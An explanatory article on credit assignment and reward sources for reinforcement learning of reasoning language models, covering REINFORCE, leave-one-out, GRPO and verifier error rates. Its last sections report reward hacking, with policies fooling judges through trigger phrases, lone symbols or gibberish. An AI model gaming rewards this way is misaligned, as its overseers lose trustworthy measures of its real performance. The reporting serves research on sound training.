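# Credit assignment and reward sources in reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning

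## What credit assignment means when a language model learns to reason

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each decision in a long sequence contributed to the final result. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying things and receiving a numerical score, the reward. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. The model writes many answers to a problem, a checker or another model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Usually only the finished answer is scored, so a single score has to guide the adjustment for every token (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in the answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of work up to July 2026, puts typical answer lengths at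 about 500 tokens for school-level problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics.

The problem is much older than language models. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, described it for programs that play chess or checkers, where a win or a loss follows a vast number of internal decisions. Minsky considered giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit, but thought this would work only if the decisions were largely independent. As one caution, he described a program that tried to learn to write 64-instruction programs by reinforcing each instruction whenever the whole program worked, and took roughly a thousand times longer than chance. Sutton's (1984) doctoral dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, took up the case in which decisions follow one another in time. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict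 by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, analyzed methods that assign credit by comparing successive predictions of the outcome. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this temporal problem from the structural problem of determining which of a network's parameters deserve credit. Only the temporal problem matters here.

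### An answer as a sequence of choices

A language model takes the text so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The sampling procedure draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker or hits a length limit. Each answer produced this way is called a rollout.

The standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning fits this process closely, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, set out. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the part of the answer written so far. The action is the next token. The policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to actions, is the language model itself. In most areas of reinforcement learning the world reacts unpredictably to an action, but here the next state is just the old prefix with one token added, so all the randomness sits in the policy. (Tools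 break this tidy picture, because a web page or a program's output enters the text from outside.)

The prompt is x, the tokens are y₁, y₂, …, and sₜ is the prefix just before token yₜ. The model receives a reward R only for the finished answer, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.

The value of a prefix, V(s), is the expected final reward if the current policy continues from there. If the reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, the value is the probability of ending up correct. It depends on the policy as well as the text, so the same half-finished proof has a higher value for a strong model than for a weak one, and its value changes during training.

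The advantage of a token is how much it raises or lowers the expected final reward compared with the policy's average choice at that point. Since appending a token leads to exactly one new prefix, the advantage is a difference between two values:

A(sₜ, yₜ) = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

After the last token, the value equals the reward, so a token's advantage is how much it changes the chance of success.

Finally, a baseline is a number that the training procedure subtracts from the reward to reduce noise. The next formulas show why subtracting it does no harm.

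### The policy gradient

The goal of training is to raise J(θ), the expected reward of an answer sampled from the policy with parameters θ. The gradient of J is the direction in parameter space in which J rises fastest. For the setting above it is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) · A(sₜ, yₜ) ]

where π(yₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to token yₜ after prefix sₜ, and E is the average over sampled answers. In words: make each sampled token more likely in proportion to its advantage (less likely, if the advantage is negative), and average over many answers.

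Changing the policy early in an answer also changes which prefixes the model encounters later. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues) proves that the policy gradient contains no separate term for this effect, which makes the gradient easy to estimate by sampling.

The formula asks for exact advantages, and nobody has those for a real language model. Much less will do. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, had already studied the following update, known as REINFORCE:

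Δθ = α · (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

Here α is a step size and b is the baseline. Every token in the answer gets the same credit, R − b. Williams proved that the average of this update is α times the gradient of expected reward, provided that the baseline does not depend on the sampled outputs.

The baseline drops out of the expected gradient because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. Raising some must lower others, and the probability-weighted average of ∇ log π over the possible tokens is zero. A baseline fixed before the token is sampled only multiplies that zero. Sutton and colleagues make the same point for a baseline that varies from state to state, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged but can greatly change the variance. They recommend using the best available estimate of the value as the baseline.

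### A three-step example

Suppose a model works through a problem in three steps, each treated as a single choice. In step 1 it picks method A or method B, with probability 0.5 each. In step 2 it does the calculation, and gets it right with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B. In step 3 it copies out the result. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

The value is 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B. The value at the start is their average, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

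In a rollout that picks A and then miscalculates, picking A raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, an advantage of +0.3. The miscalculation lowers that chance from 0.8 to 0, an advantage of −0.8. Step 3 only copies out the wrong result, so the chance stays at 0 and the advantage is 0. The three advantages add up to −0.5, which is the outcome (0) minus the starting value (0.5).

That is no accident of the numbers. Each advantage is the value after a step minus the value before it, so in the sum every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the two ends survive. Sutton used the same identity for predictions in 1988: the final error of a forecast equals the sum of the changes between successive forecasts. The exact advantages for all four possible paths are:

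| Path | Probability | Reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, calculation right | 0.4 | 1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.5 |
| A, calculation wrong | 0.1 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B, calculation right | 0.1 | 1 | −0.3 | +0.8 | 0 | +0.5 |
| B, calculation wrong | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.5 |

If every step gets the same credit, R − 0.5, instead of its exact advantage, all three steps in the failed rollout through A get −0.5. This looks wrong for step 1, because A was the better method and training has just made it less likely.

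The mistake averages out over many samples. Among rollouts that pick A, A gets a credit of +0.5 in the 80 percent that succeed and −0.5 in the 20 percent that fail. The average is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3, which is A's advantage. The same calculation for B gives −0.3.

At step 2, after A, equal credit gives a right calculation +0.5 and a wrong one −0.5, while the exact advantages are +0.2 and −0.8. Both credits are too high by 0.3. An error that is the same for every choice after a given prefix acts as a baseline, so it cancels on average. At step 3, the credit is settled before the model writes that step, so its effect on the copying tokens also cancels on average. Equal credit is therefore noisy but unbiased.

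### What the noise costs

We can calculate the size of the noise at step 1 by letting a single parameter θ control the probability of A through a logistic function. When A and B are equally likely, the derivative of the log-probability of a rollout's choice with respect to θ is +0.5 if it picks A and −0.5 if it picks B. Multiplying this derivative by the rollout's credit gives its contribution to the gradient for θ.

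| Credit for step 1 | Average push toward A | Standard deviation, one rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Exact advantage | 0.15 | 0 |
| Reward minus 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Reward, no baseline | 0.15 | 0.32 |

All three rules aim at the same place. With equal credit and the baseline, though, the noise in one rollout is larger than the signal. Bringing the standard error down to a third of the signal takes 16 rollouts with the baseline and 41 without it. (The zero in the first row comes from the even split between A and B. With uneven odds, exact advantages leave some noise too.)

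Most tokens in a 20,000-token answer may have had no bearing on the result. If every token receives the same credit or blame, the updates to the irrelevant ones cancel out only slowly. Williams found the version of REINFORCE for multi-step episodes "especially slow" in early simulations, and was not surprised, because it spreads credit or blame uniformly over all past times. Sutton and colleagues thought a learned value function was essential for rapid learning. Yet Zhang, looking back on several years of language-model training, calls giving every token the same advantage a crude approximation that works for shorter answers. How much finer credit assignment helps in practice is an empirical question that the theorem does not settle.

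Besides slowing learning, noise can leave a policy favoring the worse action, even when each update is unbiased, meaning right on average for the current policy. Williams discusses a simple two-action learner whose updates always move toward the better action on average, but which has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one. Step 1 of the example closely resembles this learner if rewards are 0 or 1 and there is no baseline. B succeeds one time in five, and each success makes B more likely. After an unlucky early run of these successes, the model may hardly ever sample A again.

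### Advantage is one measure of credit among several

Advantage compares a choice with what the policy would have done on average, so a good choice's advantage shrinks as the policy learns to make it more often. Suppose training succeeds and the model now picks A 90 percent of the time. The starting value rises to 0.74, and A's advantage falls from +0.3 to +0.06, even though A is as good a method as before.

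Zhang defines the credit of a choice as the expected difference in reward between that choice and a stated alternative, made from the same starting point and followed by the same procedure. The credit therefore depends on the alternative. Method A's credit is 0.3 when compared with the policy's even mixture of A and B, and 0.6 when compared with B alone. Zhang warns against using "credit" for causal contribution, predicted value, plausibility and information gain, since a method can estimate one of these well and another badly. Pignatelli and colleagues likewise list advantage as one of many measures of an action's influence. They give the example of a small maze in which the first move alone decides the outcome, so the later moves on a winning path contribute nothing even though they belong to an optimal policy.

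Advantage is arguably the best measure of credit for improving a policy, because it is the quantity used in the policy gradient. It is less reliable for judging whether a step was correct. The same arithmetic error has an advantage of −0.8 after method A but only −0.2 after method B, where failure was already likely.

### Five choices in every method

New training methods often combine several changes under one name. Yang and colleagues complain that, without a shared framework, it is hard to tell whether two methods differ in substance or only in framing. Five separate choices account for most of the differences between methods.

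| Choice | What it settles | Common options |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of credit | Which stretch of text shares one advantage | Token, step, turn, whole answer |
| Source of reward | Where the score comes from | A check of the final answer, a model that scores steps, another model's probabilities |
| Baseline | What to subtract from the score | Nothing, the average score of several answers, a learned prediction |
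| Sampling rule | Which answers enter the update | Fresh rollouts, older ones, a filtered selection, branches from a shared prefix |
| Update rule | How credit turns into a change of parameters | A plain gradient step, a step with a cap on its size |

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt and, in its basic form, gives the whole answer one advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits the size of each update and normally takes its baseline from a critic, a network trained alongside the policy to predict value. A process reward model, which scores the steps of an answer, is primarily a source of reward, but using one often also means assigning credit to smaller parts of the answer. Yang and colleagues find a lot of research on methods that have no critic and use the full reward actually obtained, and much less on the alternatives.

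Some of these changes only reduce noise in the gradient estimate. In the example, moving the baseline from 0 to 0.5, replacing equal credit with exact advantages, and sampling more rollouts all do this, while the average push toward A stays at 0.15. Such changes can help only by making training faster or steadier, and enough samples could in principle have the same effect.

Other changes alter what the training procedure optimizes. Suppose a step scorer rates method B highly on appearance and adds one point whenever the model picks it. The expected reward is now 1.2 for choosing B and still 0.8 for choosing A, so the average push on θ becomes −0.1, toward the method that usually fails. More samples only make the model learn to prefer B more reliably. Discounting is a less obvious example. Yang and colleagues note that language-model training commonly leaves future rewards undiscounted. With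 a discount of 0.999 per token, a correct answer 1,000 tokens away would count for about 0.37 and one 2,000 tokens away for about 0.14, so the procedure would optimize for brevity as well as correctness.

An inaccurate critic can leave the average update unchanged or change what the policy learns, depending on how the critic is used. Suppose the critic predicts 0.1 after A, where the true value is 0.8, and is right everywhere else. If the prediction serves as a baseline for step 2, the error is harmless on average. After A, a right calculation gets +0.9 and a wrong one gets −0.1. Both are 0.7 higher than they would be with the correct baseline, and this shared excess cancels in the average update. But if the training procedure credits step 1 with the change in the critic's prediction, A gets 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 and B gets −0.3. The average push on θ then changes from +0.15 to −0.025, so the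 policy learns to prefer B even though nobody meant to change the objective.

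## One reward for the whole answer

The simplest way to turn a final score into an update is to give every token of the answer the same credit. The update is then the same whether we treat each token as a separate choice or the whole answer as one choice. This is because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so multiplying each term by the same number multiplies the sum by that number. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) prefer to treat the answer as one choice, arguing that modeling partial answers is unnecessary because only finished answers receive a reward. The main remaining decision is what to subtract from the reward.

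### From REINFORCE to leave-one-out

REINFORCE gives each answer the credit R − b. The running average of all rewards so far in training is an easy baseline b to compute, but it is the same for every prompt. Suppose this average is 0.5 and the model solves a particular problem one time in ten. Nine answers out of ten then get −0.5, which pushes the model strongly away from them even though their failure was expected. A baseline of 0.1, the true value of this prompt, would give the failures −0.1 and the rare success +0.9. The average squared credit, which roughly determines the noise in the update, would fall from 0.25 to 0.09.

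Nobody knows the true value in advance, but several answers to the same prompt provide an estimate. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, worked on models that plan short routes through a set of cities, and used the rewards of the other samples as the baseline for each one. Ahmadian and colleagues brought the method to language models under the name REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO. For a group of G answers with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of answer i is

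Aᵢ = Rᵢ − bᵢ, where bᵢ = (1/(G−1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

Williams's proof requires a baseline that does not depend on the sampled output. Leaving the answer's own reward out of the baseline meets that condition and, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased.

In a group of four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of 1 because the other three rewards average 0. Each wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.33 because the other three rewards average 0.33.

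It is simpler to subtract the mean of the whole group, here 0.25, which gives 0.75 and −0.25. Each answer's reward now enters its own baseline, which breaks Williams's condition, but the only damage is a change of scale. The rewards add up to G times the group mean μ, and also to Rᵢ + (G−1)·bᵢ. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

Rᵢ − μ = ((G−1)/G) · (Rᵢ − bᵢ)

as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show. Multiplying 0.75 and −0.25 by G/(G−1), which is 4/3 here, recovers 1 and −0.33. The factor is the same for every prompt as long as the group size stays fixed, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

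In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO beat PPO at training models on human preferences. They suggested that noise matters less than it does in training from scratch, because a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. But they tested summaries and chat replies, which are far shorter than the answers of today's reasoning models.

### GRPO's extra division

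*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, introduced GRPO. Its advantage starts from the centered reward and divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Every token of answer i gets this number. For rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so the correct answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. This version averages the squared deviations over G. Code that divides by G−1 gets 1.5 and −0.5. GRPO also averages the update over the tokens of each answer and caps its size as PPO does, which the section on the update rule covers.

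| Rule | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group mean | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | −0.33 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |

The DeepSeek researchers sampled 64 answers for each question and scored them with a learned reward model. Accuracy rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

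Within this one group, all three rules agree up to scale. The correct answer's credit is three times as large as a wrong answer's and has the opposite sign. The rules differ when the model trains on many prompts, because the leave-one-out factor is the same for every group, while the standard deviation depends on how the group's answers split between correct and wrong.

### What the division does to easy and hard prompts

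For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick prove a simple formula for the size of a group's update. Take the average gradient of log-probability over the correct answers and subtract the average over the wrong ones. The update is this difference times a multiplier. With GRPO's division the multiplier is the group's standard deviation σ, and without it the multiplier is σ². If k of the G answers are correct, σ = √(k(G−k))/G. For groups of eight:

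| Correct answers | Credit without division (correct / wrong) | Credit with division (correct / wrong) | Multiplier without | Multiplier with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.88 / −0.13 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 / −0.50 | 1.00 / −1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.13 / −0.88 | 0.38 / −2.65 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, writes that the divided formula "shouts loudest" about prompts that are almost decided. That is true only of single answers, where a lone success among eight gets 2.65 and a success in an evenly split group gets 1. Among whole groups, the evenly split one still has the largest multiplier, though the division narrows the gap. Without the division, a group with one success counts 44 percent as much as an evenly split group, and with it, 66 percent as much.

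Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a question-level difficulty bias. They derive the gradient of expected reward, which contains no standard deviation. They note that reinforcement learning often normalizes advantages over a whole batch, which rescales every prompt equally, whereas GRPO rescales each prompt by its own factor. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes GRPO's length normalization and uses the reward minus the group mean as the advantage, which therefore equals RLOO's advantage times (G−1)/G.

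The division changes what training optimizes, and more samples will not remove the effect. In the limit of very large groups, Dr. GRPO raises the average success rate p, while GRPO raises the average of 2·arcsin(√p), a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1−p)), so GRPO weights a small gain in success rate by 2 on a problem the model solves half the time and by 4.6 on one it solves 5 or 95 percent of the time. Solving every problem maximizes both objectives, but they favor different problems when the model cannot improve on all of them at once.

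The same paper estimates the effect on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation would raise the share of the update going to problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 percent from 13.9 to 24.7 percent. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent, because all eight answers to such problems often get the same reward. GRPO brought the hardest quarter of the simulated problems to a 99 percent success rate, against 88 percent for Dr. GRPO. But each simulated problem had its own single parameter, so progress on one could not interfere with another. GRPO's multiplier is also at least twice as large for every group with both right and wrong answers, so some of the gap may just reflect larger updates.

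The evidence from real language models is limited. Liu and colleagues removed the standard deviation and the length normalization together, and the main benefit they found was shorter wrong answers, which suggests that it came from removing the length normalization. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares Dr. GRPO with standard GRPO on a 1-billion-parameter model. After 80 training steps, two Dr. GRPO runs reached 52.9 and 54.4 percent accuracy, and standard GRPO reached 52.6 percent. The 1.5-point gap between the two Dr. GRPO runs is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between the better run and standard GRPO.

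The division looks riskier when rewards are graded. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce the same GRPO advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, because centering and dividing remove both the level and the scale. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) focused on Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, in its simulated control tasks because the spread of rewards there could differ between groups by orders of magnitude.

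### Groups that carry no signal

If all the answers in a group get the same reward, each one equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to the update. Suppose each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others. All G are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1−p)^G. Both cannot happen at once, so the chance of a group without signal is

p^G + (1−p)^G

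For p = 0.1 and G = 8, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, so about 43 percent of the groups sampled for such a prompt are wasted.

| Success rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 66% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 92% | 53% |

On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick report that 44 percent of groups of eight and 17 percent of groups of 64 gave no signal. For 11.2 percent of the problems, Llama's attempts had either all succeeded or all failed. The share of groups without signal grew during their simulation as the policy mastered more prompts. Many training procedures discard these groups and sample replacements (see the section on sampling).

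A reward with more than two levels can let the model learn from some groups in which every answer gets the same test result. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes a GRPO setup that adjusts the test result for properties such as length. The model can then still learn from a group in which every answer succeeds, but a group in which every answer fails provides no update.

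The groups that carry signal are a biased sample. For p = 0.1 and G = 8, their mean reward averages 0.18, because groups with no successes drop out. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that correct answers to hard prompts therefore get too little credit in these groups, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not fix this. They add a correction that gives hard prompts more weight, and report better results on five mathematics benchmarks.

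The bias is milder than the title suggests. As stated in the paper, the group mean is unbiased when all groups are included. A group without signal contributes zero, so ignoring it only rescales the average centered update for that prompt without changing its direction. The correction is better understood as another choice about how much weight to give each prompt. Dr. GRPO removes extra weight from hard prompts and this method adds some, so there is no agreement yet on how much they should get.

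### What the group average can and cannot replace

In PPO, a critic predicts the value of every prefix. The group average replaces only the first of those predictions, the value of the prompt. It needs no second network, but it requires sampling several full answers per prompt and gives no estimate for any later point in an answer.

The three-step problem from the previous section shows the consequence. Suppose one rollout picks method A and succeeds, one picks A and miscalculates, and two pick B and fail. The rewards are again 1, 0, 0, 0. In the second rollout, GRPO gives −0.58 to all three steps:

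| Step in the second rollout | Exact advantage | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Picks method A | +0.3 | −0.58 |
| Miscalculates | −0.8 | −0.58 |
| Copies out the result | 0 | −0.58 |

The calculation doesn't separate the good choice from the mistake that followed it, but comparing answers recovers some of the difference. The two choices of A get 1.73 − 0.58 = +1.15 in total and the two choices of B get −1.15, so the net effect is still to make A more likely. This works because each method appears in more than one answer. Long answers soon diverge, though, and a step that occurs only once in the group can't be compared this way.

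The longer the answer, the harder it is to tell from a single reward which steps helped. Zhang cites a setup in which software agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such an agent fails after a wrong tool call on turn 3, that call gets the same penalty as the dozens of sound actions after it.

### Why open research adopted it

Saving memory was a large part of the appeal of training without a critic. A PPO critic is typically about as big as the policy, and Ahmadian and colleagues note that PPO may have to hold up to four models in memory at once. *DeepSeekMath* adds that training a critic to be accurate at every token is hard when only the last token receives a reward.

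Wei and colleagues trace the wider shift to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025 that showed how much GRPO could achieve. Open-source developers then largely abandoned critics, citing their memory use, complexity and unreliable value predictions. None of these reasons shows that equal credit trains a model better than finer credit would. Interest in critics has recently revived, as a later section describes.

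GRPO was still widely used in 2026, according to Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes one of that year's large open models, reports using GRPO to train separate specialists for different domains, with settings close to those of DeepSeek's earlier models. DeepSeek no longer uses GRPO to train the final combined model. It replaced the previous version's mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher's token probabilities on them. DeepSeek invented GRPO, so its continued use of the method is weak evidence of what other developers do.

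Researchers who use the group baseline do not all include the standard deviation in their formula. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves it out, "following recent practice", while Wei and colleagues kept it in all their language-model runs.

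## Outcome rewards: answer checks, tests, judges and votes

An outcome reward scores the finished answer once. Leave-one-out and GRPO use that score as given, and training raises it whether or not it measures what the developers wanted. The score can come from a simple rule, another model or the policy itself.

| Source | What it measures | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | Whether the final answer equals a stored reference | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form |
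| Unit tests | Whether a program gives the right output on chosen inputs | Accepts programs that fail on other inputs |
| Proof checker | Whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement | The formal statement differs from the intended problem |
| Model judge, often with a rubric | Whether another model approves of the answer | Accepts wrong answers that have certain wording |
| Majority vote | Whether the answer agrees with the policy's other answers | Rewards a shared mistake |
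| Confidence | How sure the policy is of each next token | Rewards confident errors |

### DeepSeek-R1's rules

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made rule-based rewards standard for training reasoning. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, using the sum of two equally weighted rewards. For the accuracy reward, a program compared the answer in a required box with the reference in mathematics, and compiled the model's code and ran test cases in coding. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between designated tags, but neither reward scored the reasoning itself. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

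R1's developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen such models lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. They used learned reward models to train the final R1 for helpfulness and harmlessness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them risked reward hacking. The developers also left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because no simple rule could determine whether a proof was correct.

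### How rule-based checks fail

Answer matching errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers for mathematics. More than 99 percent of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14 percent of correct answers. A checker may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", for example. The checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers on harder problems and with stronger models. Software settings also matter a great deal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations accepted from 53.8 to 95.2 percent of rewrites mathematically identical to the reference.

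Unit tests tend to err the other way, accepting incorrect programs, because a few inputs can't cover everything a program might do. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker found known-incorrect patches that passed the tests for 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Having a language model write more tests doesn't easily fix this, because the tests a model wrote to fill the gaps were defective 61.9 percent of the time and rejected even the reference patch.

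Proof checkers such as Lean are the strictest of these tools, but Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it receives. If someone translates a problem into a trivial statement, a trivial proof will pass. In their survey of training with less human supervision, Yang and colleagues add that a timeout does not show that a proof is wrong, so a correct proof can also go unrewarded.

### Judges, votes and confidence

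A model judge can compare answers written in different forms, or grade an essay against a rubric (a list of criteria). Huang and colleagues used a judge only for answers the rule had rejected. This raised the trained model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 percent, but increased training time by 25.7 percent.

A rubric with the wrong criteria can fail even when the judge applies it well. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, a strong judge's error rate in scoring medical answers did not grow, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4 percent of prompts.

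Majority voting can supply rewards without a reference answer. TTRL, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, samples a group of answers, takes the most common one as the label, and gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it. At the start of training, 37 percent of these labels were correct, but 92 percent of the rewards were, because when the label was wrong, most wrong answers usually differed from it and so correctly received no reward.

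That second figure overstates how good the rewards are. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong, two of them are 12, and the other six all differ. The vote picks 12 and gives the other six answers zero. Those six zeros are correct, so 75 percent of the rewards are right. But the only positive reward goes to a wrong answer, where an exact check would have given no signal. Training on these rewards then makes 12 more common and so more likely to win the next vote.

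TTRL, which rewards answers that match the majority vote, raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024. But Gupta and Joshi report that training on majority-vote rewards eventually collapses over longer runs on large training sets. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within some 260 steps while the reward kept rising. When a Lean proof also had to confirm the majority answer, results across three models roughly matched those from training on true answers.

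Intuitor rewards the policy's own confidence. Yang and colleagues give its reward for an answer of T tokens as

R = (1/T) · Σₜ KL(U ‖ π(· | sₜ))

where U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability and KL measures how far the policy's probabilities are from that even spread. With only two possible tokens, an even split scores 0, a 90/10 split 0.51 and a 99/1 split 1.61. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula. The reward is useful only as long as the policy tends to be surer when it is right, and training on it can weaken that link by making the policy surer of everything.

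*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) rewards answers to which a separate model, the scorer, assigns high probability. Judges preferred the trained models to their starting versions in 52.5 to 71.4 percent of comparisons on open-ended instructions. But in a test on one small model, a scorer with random weights produced a 55.8 percent win rate, compared with 70.0 percent for the best trained scorer, so some of the gain did not come from the scorer's knowledge. An answer can also be probable because it is bland or resembles the scorer's own style.

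### What random errors cost

Suppose a verifier rejects correct answers at rate a and accepts wrong ones at rate b, whatever they contain. A correct answer then has an expected reward of 1 − a, and a wrong one has b. The difference, which was 1 with a perfect verifier, is now

1 − a − b

For a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, this is 0.85. The remaining offset b is the same for all answers, so the baseline removes it.

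In the three-step example, method A succeeds 80 percent of the time and method B 20 percent. With this verifier, the expected reward is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73 for A and 0.22 for B. The gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.51, and the average push toward A shrinks from 0.15 to 0.1275. The average push still favors A, but the signal is smaller and the noise slightly larger, so it now takes 26 rollouts instead of 16 to reduce the standard error to a third of the signal.

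*Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that noise mainly slows learning as long as 1 − a − b is positive. At zero the rewards provide no learning signal, and below zero training favors wrong answers. Lv and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarize, reversed the rewards for 40 percent of questions. A Qwen model still reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent reversed, which the formula does not predict.

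Gupta and Joshi also collect measured error rates. The last column below applies the formula to them.

| Verifier | Rejects correct (a) | Accepts wrong (b) | 1 − a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Model judge, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| Weak judge, medical rubrics | 6.8% | 10.3% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge, science rubrics | 4.4% | 19.8% | 0.76 |

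Because the rows come from different test sets, small differences between them mean little. The wrong answers for the AceMath model were synthetic corruptions, which may have been unusually easy to spot.

### Errors that the policy can seek out

The formula fails when errors depend on what the answer contains. Suppose a judge accepts every answer that opens with a certain phrase and is otherwise perfect. The policy uses the phrase in 5 percent of its answers, right and wrong alike, and half of all its answers are correct. On a test sample, the judge rejects no correct answers and accepts only 5 percent of wrong ones, so it looks accurate. But using the phrase raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every answer opens with it, b is 1, the signal factor is 0, and correct answers get the same reward as wrong ones.

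Egashira and colleagues planted errors like this in arithmetic tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, training with a checker that accepted answers containing "python" lowered accuracy to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for a clean checker. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because doing so earned too little reward.

Policies also find loopholes that nobody planted. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge, which improved its precision and recall on a fixed test set. When they used it to train a policy, the reward surged after about 450 iterations, while scores from GPT-4o, a more reliable grader, kept falling. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol such as "{" or long gibberish.

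A different judge, which gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's scores throughout. Isolated symbols had fooled the small judge 23.6 percent of the time even before fine-tuning, but the policy never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find it. If so, a stronger model may exploit a judge that held up when training a weaker one.

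Most evidence that training tolerates bad verifiers comes from studies of random errors, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges that its controlled experiments leave out persistent blind spots. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tests such blind spots on decisions where a program can compute exactly which reasons matter. In every replication, training on a verifier that checked only whether the cited reasons were sufficient reduced the true reward.

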